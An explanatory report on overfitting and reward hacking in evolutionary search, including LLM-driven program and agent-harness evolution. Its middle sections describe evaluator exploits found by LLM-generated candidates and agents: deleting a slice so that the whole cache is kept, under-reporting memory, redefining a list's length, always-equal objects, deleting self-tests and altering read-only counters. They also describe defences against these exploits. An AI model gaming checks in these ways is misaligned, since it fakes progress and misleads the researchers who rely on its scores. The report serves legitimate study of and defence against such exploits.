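# Overfitting in evolutionary training and evaluation criteria that reward generalisation

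## Evolutionary search and the environment that scores it

Evolutionary search is a family of trial-and-error methods for finding good solutions to a problem. Each method keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores them, drops some of the weaker ones and makes new candidates by altering and combining the rest. Engineers use these methods when they can measure how good a solution is but have no procedure for deriving one. They have used them to fit formulas to data, design controllers for walking robots and, in the last few years, write software with the help of large language models.

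The selection step receives only a candidate's score, which comes from a limited number of tests. A search can therefore end with a candidate that does well on the tests but poorly at its intended task. A candidate overfits if it gained its score by fitting peculiarities of the tests that do not recur elsewhere, and generalises if it does about as well in situations outside the tests.

In this report, a *candidate* is one program, formula, neural network or other object in the search. A *case* is one input, task or starting situation on which a candidate is scored. The *evaluation environment* is everything that determines the score.

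### One generation

Suppose a programmer wants a formula that gives the right output for every whole number from −10 to 10. The correct formula is x² + x, but the programmer does not know this and has only four examples: 0 gives 0, 1 gives 2, 2 gives 6 and 3 gives 12. An evolutionary search can build formulas from x, whole numbers, addition, multiplication and absolute value. It starts with a population of four random formulas.

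| Candidate | Outputs on 0, 1, 2, 3 | Cases right | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| x · x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 1 of 4 | 1.5 |
| x + 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 of 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 of 4 | 4 |

Evaluation comes first. The environment runs every formula on every case, compares the outputs with the right answers and combines each candidate's results into one number, its *fitness*. The last two columns show two ways of calculating fitness, and they give different winners because x + x gets the most cases right but x · x has the lowest average error.

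Selection then determines which formulas leave descendants. Suppose the best two survive. Under either score, these are x + x and x · x. A harsher rule that kept only the best formula would have kept a different one under each score. *Selection pressure* is how strongly differences in fitness change a candidate's chance of leaving descendants.

Variation makes new formulas out of the survivors. Recombination, or crossover, moves a piece of one parent into another. Replacing the first x in x + x with x · x gives the child x · x + x, which is right on all four cases. Mutation changes a parent at random. Replacing one x in x · x with 3 gives the child 3 · x, which is right on two cases. Children inherit most of their parts from their parents, so whatever made the parents fit tends to spread. The two survivors and their two children form the next generation, and the cycle starts again. This example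 is lucky, because a real run usually takes many generations and most children are no better than their parents.

### What varies and what scores it

The example comes from *genetic programming*, in which the candidates are computer programs or formulas, often written as trees whose branches the search can swap. A standard use is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of measurements. The score is the distance between the formula's predictions and the measured values.

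In evolutionary robotics the candidate is usually a controller, a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The search varies the strengths of the network's connections and sometimes its wiring. Researchers score a controller by letting it run the robot, usually in a physics simulator, and measuring a result such as the distance the robot covers. Each case is one starting position or one stretch of terrain.

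Traditional genetic programming needs a person to specify the allowed mutations, and good ones are hard to design. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to generate new programs instead. Their system, FunSearch, typically shows the model two earlier programs in ascending order of score and prompts it to write the next one. A database of programs evolves while the model stays fixed. The user supplies a function that scores solutions and, usually, a skeleton of the program in which only the critical part varies. In online bin packing, for example, items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. The skeleton handles the bookkeeping, and the evolving part is a short function that gives each bin a priority. FunSearch runs every new program on a set of inputs,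 discards those that exceed the time or memory limits or give invalid outputs, and combines each remaining program's scores across the inputs, for instance by taking the mean.

FunSearch also gives a clean example of selection pressure as a number. It groups programs that have the same score on every input into clusters, and picks cluster $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

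The temperature $T$ sets the selection pressure. A cluster that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent if $T = 1$, and about 55 times as likely if $T = 0.25$ (both temperatures are illustrative). FunSearch lowers the temperature as programs accumulate, then resets it.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. It works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses thousands of language model samples rather than the millions FunSearch used, and a single evaluation can run for hours. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced a private preview for Google Cloud customers that December,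 and the system became generally available in July 2026.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, in two modes. In *search mode*, a candidate is a program that searches for one good mathematical object, such as a dense packing of 11 shapes, within a fixed time, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Overfitting is not a worry in this mode, because mathematicians can study and check the object itself and don't need the program afterwards. In *generaliser mode*, the candidate has to solve the problem for any size n but is scored on a range of sizes, so it could overfit to those sizes.

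Several open-source frameworks, including OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, now follow the same pattern. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) calls such systems "evolutionary coding agents" and defines them as having a task with an executable evaluator, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that write new programs, and a procedure that selects what feeds the next round.

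The most recent target is the *agent harness*. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. Its harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, whose weights stay fixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes the harness as the code that determines what information the model receives at each step, which tools it can call, what stays when the conversation grows long and when a task counts as finished. In the usual loop, a solver works through benchmark tasks with the current harness, a proposer (typically a strong language model) reads the records and edits the harness, and the solver tries again. The score is usually the share of tasks solved or an average mark.

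How much of the evolutionary apparatus survives here varies a lot:

- Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, keep a population, and a typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. There is no rule for choosing parents, since the proposer may read the code, scores and logs of any earlier harness.
- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score, falls with the number of children it already has, and never reaches zero.
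- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, have no population at all. They run one line of descent for three rounds, keep the edits that later results support and revert those that do harm.

The third is evolution only in a loose sense, but a score on a small set of tasks still influences which changes are kept, so it has the same overfitting problem.

### The score on the cases and the score that matters

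Write $s(h, c)$ for the score of candidate $h$ on case $c$. A search with cases $c_1, \dots, c_n$ usually works with the average

$$\hat F(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(h, c_i).$$

The user cares about something else, the expected score over the whole range of situations for which the solution is wanted. If $D$ is the distribution of those situations, this is

$$F(h) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[\,s(h, c)\,].$$

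The *generalisation gap* is the difference, $\hat F(h) - F(h)$.

In the example, let $s$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $D$ give equal weight to the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10. The formula x · x + x has an average score of 1 on the four cases and an expected score of 1, so its gap is zero. The formula x · x + |x| is also right on all four cases, but it is wrong on all 10 negative numbers, so its expected score is 11/21, or about 0.52, and its gap is about 0.48.

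The goal in work on harnesses has the same form. Lee and colleagues look for the harness with the highest expected reward over a distribution of tasks, and *AutoDesign* (2026), which evolves harnesses for design work, defines a harness's quality as an expectation over tasks. Both expectations also average over the language model's randomness, since the same harness can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A measured score therefore depends partly on luck even when the tasks stay the same.

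The same $s$ appears in both averages. The expected score equals true performance only if $s$ measures what the user wants. If the scoring code has a flaw that a candidate can exploit, the score may be too high on both the search cases and every new case, and the gap will look small.

$F$ is almost never computable, so researchers estimate it from cases that the search did not use. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, recommend dividing the data in three. *Training* cases supply the fitness during the search, *validation* cases help to spot overfitted candidates and choose among the rest, and *test* cases estimate how well the chosen candidate does on unseen data. In the running example, suppose that x · x + x and x · x + |x| end the search tied at four out of four. A validation case such as −4, which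 should give 12, separates them because the second formula gives 20. The test cases must be separate from the validation cases because a score used to pick the winner is no longer a neutral estimate of how good the winner is. So only the test cases are strictly *held out*, meaning that the search never uses them to propose or select anything.

Papers use different names for the tasks on which the search runs, which can mislead readers. Lee and colleagues call their training cases the "search set". Yang and colleagues use an "evolution split" of 20 software repairs for each of eight programming languages and keep 50 others per language for the final test. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve harnesses, calls its 160 search tasks "validation" and reserves 448 more for the end.

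A difference in score between two sets of cases does not always show whether a rule has overfitted. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a bin-packing rule on generated instances of one size, then tested it on four benchmark sets with increasing numbers of items. The rule wasted 5.30% of bins, relative to a theoretical minimum, on the set that matched the training size, and 2.47% on the set with the largest instances. But best fit, a standard rule that involves no training, also improved, from 5.81% to 4.94%, so some of the change came from the instances themselves. Attributing a gap to overfitting requires search cases and unseen cases from the same distribution, or at least a baseline that was not trained on either set.

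### Selection acts only on what the environment registers

On the four search cases, x · x + x and x · x + |x| give identical outputs, so selection cannot favour either one. A larger population, more generations or stronger selection pressure would not help. Adding a single case, −1 with the answer 0, would distinguish them, because x · x + x gives 0 and x · x + |x| gives 2. In general, selection can act only on differences that the evaluation environment registers. Everything else about a candidate depends on chance and on what the source of variation produces.

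That makes the environment an object of design, and it has four parts.

A task that every candidate solves, or that none solves, gives selection no basis for choosing among them. To avoid uninformative tasks in their benchmark, Huang and colleagues ran 12 different harnesses on 2,329 tasks and checked, for each task, whether the harnesses that did better on all the other tasks also did better on this one. They removed the 397 tasks for which the correlation was zero or negative. From the rest they picked the most responsive tasks at each level of difficulty, which made the collection harder than the original. On the tasks from BrowseComp, a test of web research, the average score was 0.444 before selection and 0.271 after. An average over such a collection is better for comparing harnesses but a poorer estimate of performance on the original mix.

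The *simulator* is whatever produces a candidate's behaviour on a case. For a robot, it is the physics engine. If the simulated floor always has the same friction, a gait that depends on that exact friction scores as well as one that would also work on carpet. For a harness, the simulator is the sandbox in which the agent acts, together with the fixed language model inside the harness, so a harness can overfit to that model's behaviour.

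The *scoring code* turns behaviour into a number. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues describe concerns cylinders that all have to touch one another. A score that counts touching cylinders treats a near miss and a hopeless arrangement alike. They used a continuous score based on the distances instead, and the search went faster and further. (Scoring code can also have loopholes, and they ran into those as well.)

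The *combining rule* merges the results from many cases, which discards information. In the example, x + x and 3 · x each get two of the four cases right, so their averages are the same, even though the first is right on 0 and 1 and the second on 0 and 2. FunSearch keeps the full list of scores for each program and uses it to group programs into clusters. When Lee and colleagues care about both accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read, they keep the two measures separate and drop a harness only if another is at least as good on both and better on one.

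The principle concerns selection, but variation, the other half of the loop, can also be biased. Random mutation of formula trees doesn't particularly favour x over |x|, but a language model that has learned from human code might well write the more natural formula first. Lee and colleagues argue that coding models tend to propose coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded answers, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise say their model is biased towards code that resembles what people write. If they are right, a search driven by a language model can find a general solution even when its evaluation environment doesn't favour one.

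## Memorising, exploiting the evaluator and specialising

A candidate that is not a general solution can still earn a high score in three ways. It can *memorise* by overfitting to the search cases. It can *exploit the evaluator* (also called reward hacking) by taking advantage of a flaw in the scoring. Or it can *specialise* by solving the task properly in only some of the situations that might matter.

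Memorising, exploiting the evaluator and specialising look the same during the search because each produces a good score, but they call for different responses. Adding cases helps against memorising but doesn't fix an evaluator flaw that affects every case. Specialising may be what the user wanted.

### One test for each

A researcher can distinguish memorising, exploiting the evaluator and specialising by changing one part of the evaluation environment at a time and rescoring the finished candidate. If the score falls when new cases of the same kind replace the search cases, the candidate memorised the search cases. If it falls when someone repairs the scoring code, the candidate exploited a flaw in that code. If the score holds after both changes but falls when the range of situations changes, the candidate specialised.

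This example reuses the earlier search for the formula x² + x, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the search cases. The user cares mainly about whole numbers from 0 to 10, and candidates can now be Python programs. The table gives the share of right answers for four candidates.

| Candidate | Search cases | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10, scoring repaired | −10 to 10, scoring repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x · x + x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
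| Table of the four answers, 0 for anything else | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Object that counts as equal to anything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x · x + \|x\| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |

The table of answers fails as soon as the cases change. The third candidate relies on Python letting a program define an object for which every `==` comparison is true. If the scoring code uses `==` to check answers, it marks this object correct on every possible case, and only a repair to the code, such as first checking that the output is a whole number, exposes it. The formula x · x + |x| is correct for the range the user cares about but fails on negative numbers.

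The three tests correspond to three parts of one difference. Let $s$ be the scoring code used in the search, $s^*$ a version without flaws, $D$ the distribution that supplied the search cases and $D'$ a wider one. Write $F_{s,D}(h)$ for the expected score of candidate $h$ under $s$ and $D$. Then

$$\hat F_s(h) - F_{s^*,D'}(h) = \underbrace{\hat F_s(h) - F_{s,D}(h)}_{\text{memorising}} + \underbrace{F_{s,D}(h) - F_{s^*,D}(h)}_{\text{exploiting}} + \underbrace{F_{s^*,D}(h) - F_{s^*,D'}(h)}_{\text{specialising}}.$$

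The memorising term is the generalisation gap, which leaves out the other two.

The labels depend on the range the user declares. If the user had wanted −10 to 10, x · x + |x| would count as overfitted, because four non-negative numbers are a poor sample of that range. The tests are also limited in practice, because nobody can repair a flaw before finding it. Every solution fails somewhere, so a drop in performance on a wider range matters only if someone wants the solution to work there. Any drop also has to be compared with a baseline's, as with the bin-packing rules.

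### Degrees of generalisation

A candidate that passes the redraw test has generalised only to new cases of the same kind. Cases are *out of distribution* if they come from a *shifted distribution*, which keeps the task but changes the mix or character of the cases, or from a *new task*, which changes what the candidate has to do.

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested evolved agent harnesses at several of these distances. They evolved one harness on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, in which an agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. The agent succeeds only if its code passes functional tests and blocks a known attack. They tested the harness on 30 unseen tasks of the same kind, on 30 tasks with crash types that did not appear in the search, and on BaxBench, a different benchmark in which the agent writes complete server applications.

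| Tasks | Success before evolution (%) | Success after evolution (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search tasks | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| Unseen tasks of the same kind | 50.0 | 86.7 |
| Unseen types of crash | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Different benchmark | 42.9 | 57.1 |

The evolved harness scored higher on unseen tasks than on its search tasks, probably because the unseen tasks were easier and the scores were noisy. The original harness also did slightly better on the unseen tasks, and a single task is worth 3.3 points. The evolved harness's improvement over the original is more informative. It was 30 points on the search tasks, 30 on unseen types of crash, and about 14 on the other benchmark.

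A second harness, evolved on BaxBench, was tested on a new task format in which the agent writes a single function from a description. The share of functions that both worked and were secure rose by 14.3 points. Security alone rose by 15.5 points but functionality fell by 2.0, so a harness can generalise in one respect and get worse in another on the same new task format.

### Lookup tables, exceptions and replayed routes

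The form of a program is not enough to identify memorising, because a stored table is memorising only when the situations that matter go beyond its entries. For example, a table of sums for all pairs of single digits has 100 entries, and it is a complete solution if the user will only ever add single digits.

The same applies to a rule with exceptions. Leap years are the years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. These exceptions are part of the rule and recur in years that no search case covered. Suppose a search produces the rule "divisible by 4, except 1900". The exception looks like a patch for one search case, but the program is right for every year from 1801 to 2099. It is correct for a user checking birth dates, but for a user scheduling events in 2100, it has overfitted to a detail of the search cases.

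A harder case is the Santa Fe ant trail, which John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) made a standard test problem. A simulated ant starts in the corner of a 32-by-32 grid whose edges wrap around. Food lies on 89 squares along a winding trail with gaps, some at corners. A candidate program can turn the ant left or right, move it forward, and test whether there is food on the square directly ahead. The program runs repeatedly until time runs out, and the score is the amount of food eaten. There is one trail and one starting position, so the evaluation consists of a single case.

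Very different programs could reach 89. One might follow the food while it can detect some and search left, right and ahead whenever the trail breaks off. Another might never use the sensor and instead replay a long list of moves that happens to trace this trail. A third might use the sensor but search in a pattern that suits only the gaps on this trail, in the order they occur.

Whether the replayed route counts as memorising depends on which other trails matter. Someone has to specify this, because the redraw test needs a distribution to draw from and a single trail does not define one. If the aim is to collect the food on this one trail, the route is a full solution. If the aim is to follow trails with the same kinds of gap, the route will fail on nearly all of them and the food-following program may do well. If the aim is to find food in any layout, the food-following program may fail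 too, because it has never had to cross a longer gap.

Even without settling the question, an experimenter can test whether the search has produced a program that replays a fixed route or one that follows food. Starting the ant one square further along the trail makes every turn of a replayed route come one square late, but a program that follows food should barely be affected. Replacing the sensor's readings with random ones ruins a food-following program and leaves a replayed route unchanged. Each check takes at most one extra run.

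### Exploits and their repairs

When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy determines which entries to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved such policies with OpenEvolve. Each candidate rates the tokens and returns a list of those to keep. The environment measures how well the model does on RULER, a set of 13 tests of finding and tracking information in long texts.

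Two runs produced policies that supposedly discarded 88% of the cache but scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with its entire cache. The researchers therefore checked which tokens the policies kept, and found that they kept all of them. The original code used a function that reorders a list so that the k best entries come last, then selected those entries with `[-k:]`. A mutation had deleted `[-k:]`, so the program returned the whole list, and the environment didn't check its length.

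The researchers restored the instruction, added a length check and rescored the same two policies. One fell to 68.2 and the other to 27.0. ChunkKV, a policy designed by people, scores 69.2, so one policy was respectable and the other very poor, although their earlier scores were identical. Testing on new cases had not revealed the problem. The search used only a fraction of RULER, but both policies also scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, because a policy that throws nothing away does well on any text.

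The same exploit also led the search to discard a real discovery. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored about 90.7 without using the exploit, and its policy was close to the best one the researchers ever found. By iteration 1,264, a program that omitted the `[-k:]` had overtaken it with a score near 96.

In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) found a subtler exploit in a different kind of cache, one that keeps copies of frequently requested data. Their candidates were rules for choosing which object to remove from a full cache, and a simulator scored them by how often a requested object was already in the cache. Each rule had to report how much memory it used to store its own data about each object. Many of the evolved rules, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to decide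 whether another object would fit, so these rules held more objects than the cache had space for.

It is unclear how much of their advantage came from the flaw. Before any repair, an appendix reports a 3% to 5.1% improvement over FIFO, a simple rule that removes the oldest object, and attributes it only partly to the under-reporting. The main text gives 1.2% to 13.66% for the best rule after the researchers corrected the code by hand. These figures aren't comparable enough to subtract one from the other, but they suggest that a candidate can exploit a flaw and still contain a useful idea.

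AlphaEvolve's users have reported similar exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One found that the system had defined a new type of list that returned a false length to the scoring function. Another recalled that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". One way to prevent the list exploit is to convert every output to plain numbers before measuring anything, so that none of the candidate's code runs during scoring.

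Yu and colleagues also report an evolved harness with perfect scores of 100, which they attribute to reward hacking. They conclude that any rule that accepts candidates on search-set feedback alone can be exploited, and that candidates must also be checked on held-out tasks. This check helps if the flaw is confined to the search tasks, but it would not have helped with the KV cache policies, because the flaw there was in how every task was scored.

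### Defences during the search

All these repairs came after someone noticed something odd. Three kinds of defence are meant to block exploits during the search.

An *output invariant* is a property that every valid output must have, whatever strategy produced it. After the `[-k:]` incident, Poudel and colleagues required policies that choose individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number of distinct positions, all within the text. The environment treats output that breaks this rule as invalid, so the policy gets no score instead of a low one. This check blocks the one known exploit, because a policy that keeps everything cannot pass it, but there is no comparable evidence that it would block exploits nobody has thought of.

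Locking the scoring code stops a search from rewriting it if the lock is enforced. In the run that lost the honest policy, the deleted instruction was in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention these markers, and the code that applied the edits did not reject changes outside the permitted region. Yu and colleagues enforce their limits in software. Each type of edit has a list of permitted directories, and the system undoes any change elsewhere. They also protect the harness's self-tests, small checks that every new version must pass. These tests are part of the code that evolves, and the easiest way to pass one is to delete it, so the system rejects a new version if any test from its parent is missing.

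AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, yet Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as a frequent failure. As the redefined list shows, a candidate can mislead the scoring code through its output without changing the code.

Dwivedula and colleagues go further and restrict what the language model may write. It supplies only a small function that ranks objects or computes a value, in a language without pointers or unbounded loops. Trusted code does all the memory accounting, so a candidate cannot misreport its memory use. Too tight a restriction also excludes good solutions. When they let the model choose only among eight objects preselected by LRU, which removes the least recently used object, the best evolved rule beat FIFO (first in, first out) by 0.05% to 7.76%, only slightly more than the 0.04% to 7.53% that LRU achieves alone.

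The third defence is to have a second agent read each candidate's code before the candidate can become a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on a packing problem in which 26 circles have to fit into a unit square without overlapping, and the score is the sum of their radii. The second agent flagged 7.8% of candidates in one setting and 16.6% in another when a stronger model wrote the programs, but none when a weaker model wrote them.

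These figures show that the inspector raised objections, but the evidence that it improved the search is weak. Each setting had only two runs, and the paper gives no rates for false alarms or missed exploits. It credits inspection with better results for the stronger model, but its table doesn't support this. With inspection, the best scores were 2.63599 and 2.63110. Without it, both settings reached 2.63599 after the researchers had discarded all scores above 3. Inspection also used part of a fixed budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

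Discarding scores above 3 was itself an output invariant, and geometry justifies it. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so $\pi \sum r_i^2 \le 1$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\Big)^2 \le 26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2 \le \frac{26}{\pi},$$

so the sum of the radii is at most about 2.88. Without inspection, the stronger model's runs produced "scores" above 10 billion. One line of code removes these, and an inspector earns its cost only on exploits that stay within the possible range.

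Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. Poudel and colleagues expect nearly the opposite and recommend more capable models because they think such models will respect a rule that nothing enforces. Both claims have little evidence behind them, since Ishibashi and colleagues compared two models on one problem, and Poudel and colleagues relied on experience with a weaker model without testing the recommendation directly. Dwivedula and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced their simple loop with a full coding agent built on the same model. The agent's rules did not under-report memory, but four out of ten modified counters they were only supposed to read.

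Another option is to inspect the experiment before it starts. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent that looks for known weaknesses in the scoring function. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common exploits but acknowledge that the evidence is limited, and new exploits still emerged during the runs.

### When a narrow solution is the aim

AlphaEvolve's search mode is the clearest example. The user wants one mathematical object, so there are no other cases and the redraw test does not apply. The repair test still applies, because a packing with a hidden overlap is worthless.

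Caching in computer systems is a less extreme example. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 established caching rules on 106 records of real storage traffic, each from a different customer. No rule was best on even half of the records, and the leading rules changed with the size of the cache. An operator who knows the workload can therefore gain from a rule that suits it, even if that rule would do badly elsewhere. The evolved rules cut the share of requests that missed the cache by up to half in particular settings. Memorising is still a danger, because the search used only past traffic and the operator needs the rule to work on future traffic. The appropriate test is a later recording from the same customer.

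Specialising becomes a fault when the user wants a wider range than the search covered. Poudel and colleagues first evolved their policies with only 12% of the cache discarded, and the best policy scored 85.5. At other settings, it was roughly 20 points behind standard methods with 25% discarded and 40 points behind with 83% discarded. The scoring had no flaw to repair, so they moved the search to 83% and gave the candidates different information. The resulting policy ranked first among the methods they compared in all 12 settings with at least 75% discarded. This policy is also specialised. It favours recent text, which suits where the information is hidden in RULER, but it does worse than an older method on questions that require understanding a long document.

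Some specialisation is hard to see from outside. The circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a single chip in the 1990s, for example, relied on physical quirks of that chip. Yu and colleagues try to make specialisation visible in harnesses by storing general and benchmark-specific parts in separate directories. Before each edit, a model checks whether the agent could find out the relevant fact for itself while working. If it could, the edit goes into the general part and must include a step that finds out the fact. If the fact is a fixed rule of the benchmark, the edit goes into the specific part. On a different benchmark the system loads only the general part, as it did for the transfer results described above.

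### Inventive solutions and exploits

People use evolutionary search partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of. Exploits are also unexpected, and a high score alone does not distinguish them from the solutions people wanted.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, contains both kinds. In work by Karl Sims in the 1990s, virtual creatures evolved to move fast, and some became tall, rigid towers that reached a high speed by falling over instead of locomoting. The fix was to let each creature settle at the start of the simulation before measuring anything. In another experiment, researchers evolved many gaits for a six-legged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They expected the category with no foot contact to stay empty, but the search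 found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

Both results broke an unwritten assumption of the designers. The falling towers are useless to anyone who wants creatures that travel, but the elbow walk covers ground and would be valuable for a robot with damaged feet. Whether such a result is useful depends on the purpose of the experiment, which the score only partly expresses.

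Small improvements are also hard to judge because a candidate can exploit the checker's tolerance for rounding errors. On the packing problem with 26 circles, the best human result is 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's is 2.6358. If a checker ignored overlaps of up to 0.00014, a candidate could take the human packing and enlarge every radius by 0.00007. This would add 26 × 0.00007, or about 0.0018, to the score, which is the difference between the two records. (There is no suggestion that AlphaEvolve did this.) The candidate's score would match that of a better arrangement, but an exact check of the coordinates would tell them apart.

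The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. They seldom read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines, and relied on pictures of the objects the programs built and on the shape of the score curve. Some left a run going to see whether simpler solutions would appear. One still could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Many rewrote their scoring functions several times, because unwanted solutions often revealed conditions they had forgotten to state.

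## Why selection amplifies overfitting

A candidate can overfit by chance, before any selection takes place. For example, the formula x · x + |x| fits the four search cases whether or not a search selects it. Selection makes overfitting worse, and a simple model can show why.

Write $T$ for a candidate's true performance (it no longer stands for a temperature) and $E$ for its case-specific fit, the part of the score that comes from peculiarities of the search cases. $E$ is the candidate's generalisation gap, and it is negative for a candidate that the search cases happen to underrate. The argument has four premises:

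1. A candidate's score is $T + E$.
2. Candidates differ in both $T$ and $E$.
3. Selection depends only on the sum.
4. Children inherit both from their parents.

If all four hold, selection raises $E$ along with $T$, and the gap grows from one generation to the next.

### Testing the premises

The score equals $T + E$ by definition, since $E$ is whatever remains after subtracting $T$.

Candidates usually differ in $E$ when there are few cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in loops where a language model rewrites its own instruction. In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it solved more of a fixed set of selection questions than the current version did. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer required (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving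 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang estimated true performance on another 600 questions that the loop never used.

Rewriting an instruction changed many individual answers, and the variance of that change was roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per question. At a variance of 0.1, the measured difference between a new version and the current one has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1/16} \approx 0.08$, or 8 percentage points, with 16 selection questions and 2 points with 256. Some of this error is common to all four new versions, because they are compared with the same current version on the same questions, and this common error cannot affect which of the four scores highest. The part specific to each version made up 44% to 60% of the variance.

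Differences in $T$ are less dependable. The true effects of the new versions in one generation typically had a standard deviation of about 7 points on TREC, but only 0.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model on Banking77. In the second setting, a version wins a small test mostly by luck.

Selection depends only on the score in an ordinary search, although designers can add other criteria, such as simplicity or novelty.

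An exact copy of a deterministic program inherits both its parent's $T$ and its parent's $E$, because the program gets the same score every time it runs on the same cases. A mutated child keeps only the share of each that comes from the parts the mutation left unchanged. That share varies between kinds of program, and the size of the long-run gap depends heavily on it.

### One round of selection

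Suppose $T$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed across candidates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score $T + E$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10 candidates has an expected score of about 2.18. By symmetry, $T$ and $E$ each contribute half of this on average, about 1.09.

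The best of 1,000 candidates scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Its true performance and the gap between its score and true performance are each about 2.29 of their own standard deviations above average. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles both.

When the variances differ, the gain splits in proportion to them. If $S$ is a candidate's score, measured from the average, then

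$$\mathbb{E}[\,T \mid S\,] = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(T) + \operatorname{var}(E)}\; S.$$

The fraction is the share of a measured gain that is real. Animal breeders use the same relation, called the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yields, the next generation improves by the parents' advantage multiplied by the heritability, which is the share of the variation that passes to offspring.

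Hu and Tang tested a version of this formula on data. They split their 600 unused questions into two parts, picked the best new version of each generation on one part, and measured on the other what share of its advantage over its siblings remained. They repeated this with 200 random splits in each of nine settings. The formula's predictions of this share were off by 0.064 on average, and by 0.034 when the calculation used the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one. With 16 selection questions, the share that remained ranged from 1% to 51%.

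Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for any decision in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. If three options have equal true values and each estimate has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. Real differences between the options shrink this bias. According to a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), it is 0.54 when the true values of neighbouring options differ by 1 and 0.07 when they differ by 3, because the best option then nearly always has the highest estimate.

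### Many generations

An evolutionary search repeats the selection, and each winner becomes a parent. Suppose a parent has 10 mutants, and each mutation changes $T$ and $E$ by independent random amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search keeps the best mutant and discards the parent. On average, each generation adds 1.09 to $T$ and 1.09 to $E$.

Measurement noise, such as the randomness of the language model inside a harness, behaves differently because children don't inherit it. The winner of a round has probably been lucky, so its score is too high, but its children's runs draw new noise. The table compares the two, with noise of the same size as $E$.

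| Generations | True performance | Gap if children inherit $E$ | Gap if $E$ is fresh noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 1.09 |

Real searches can fall between the last two columns. If a child keeps on average a fraction $r$ of its parent's $E$, the gap levels off at $1.09/(1-r)$. This limit is 10.9 when $r = 0.9$, and it grows without bound as $r$ approaches 1.

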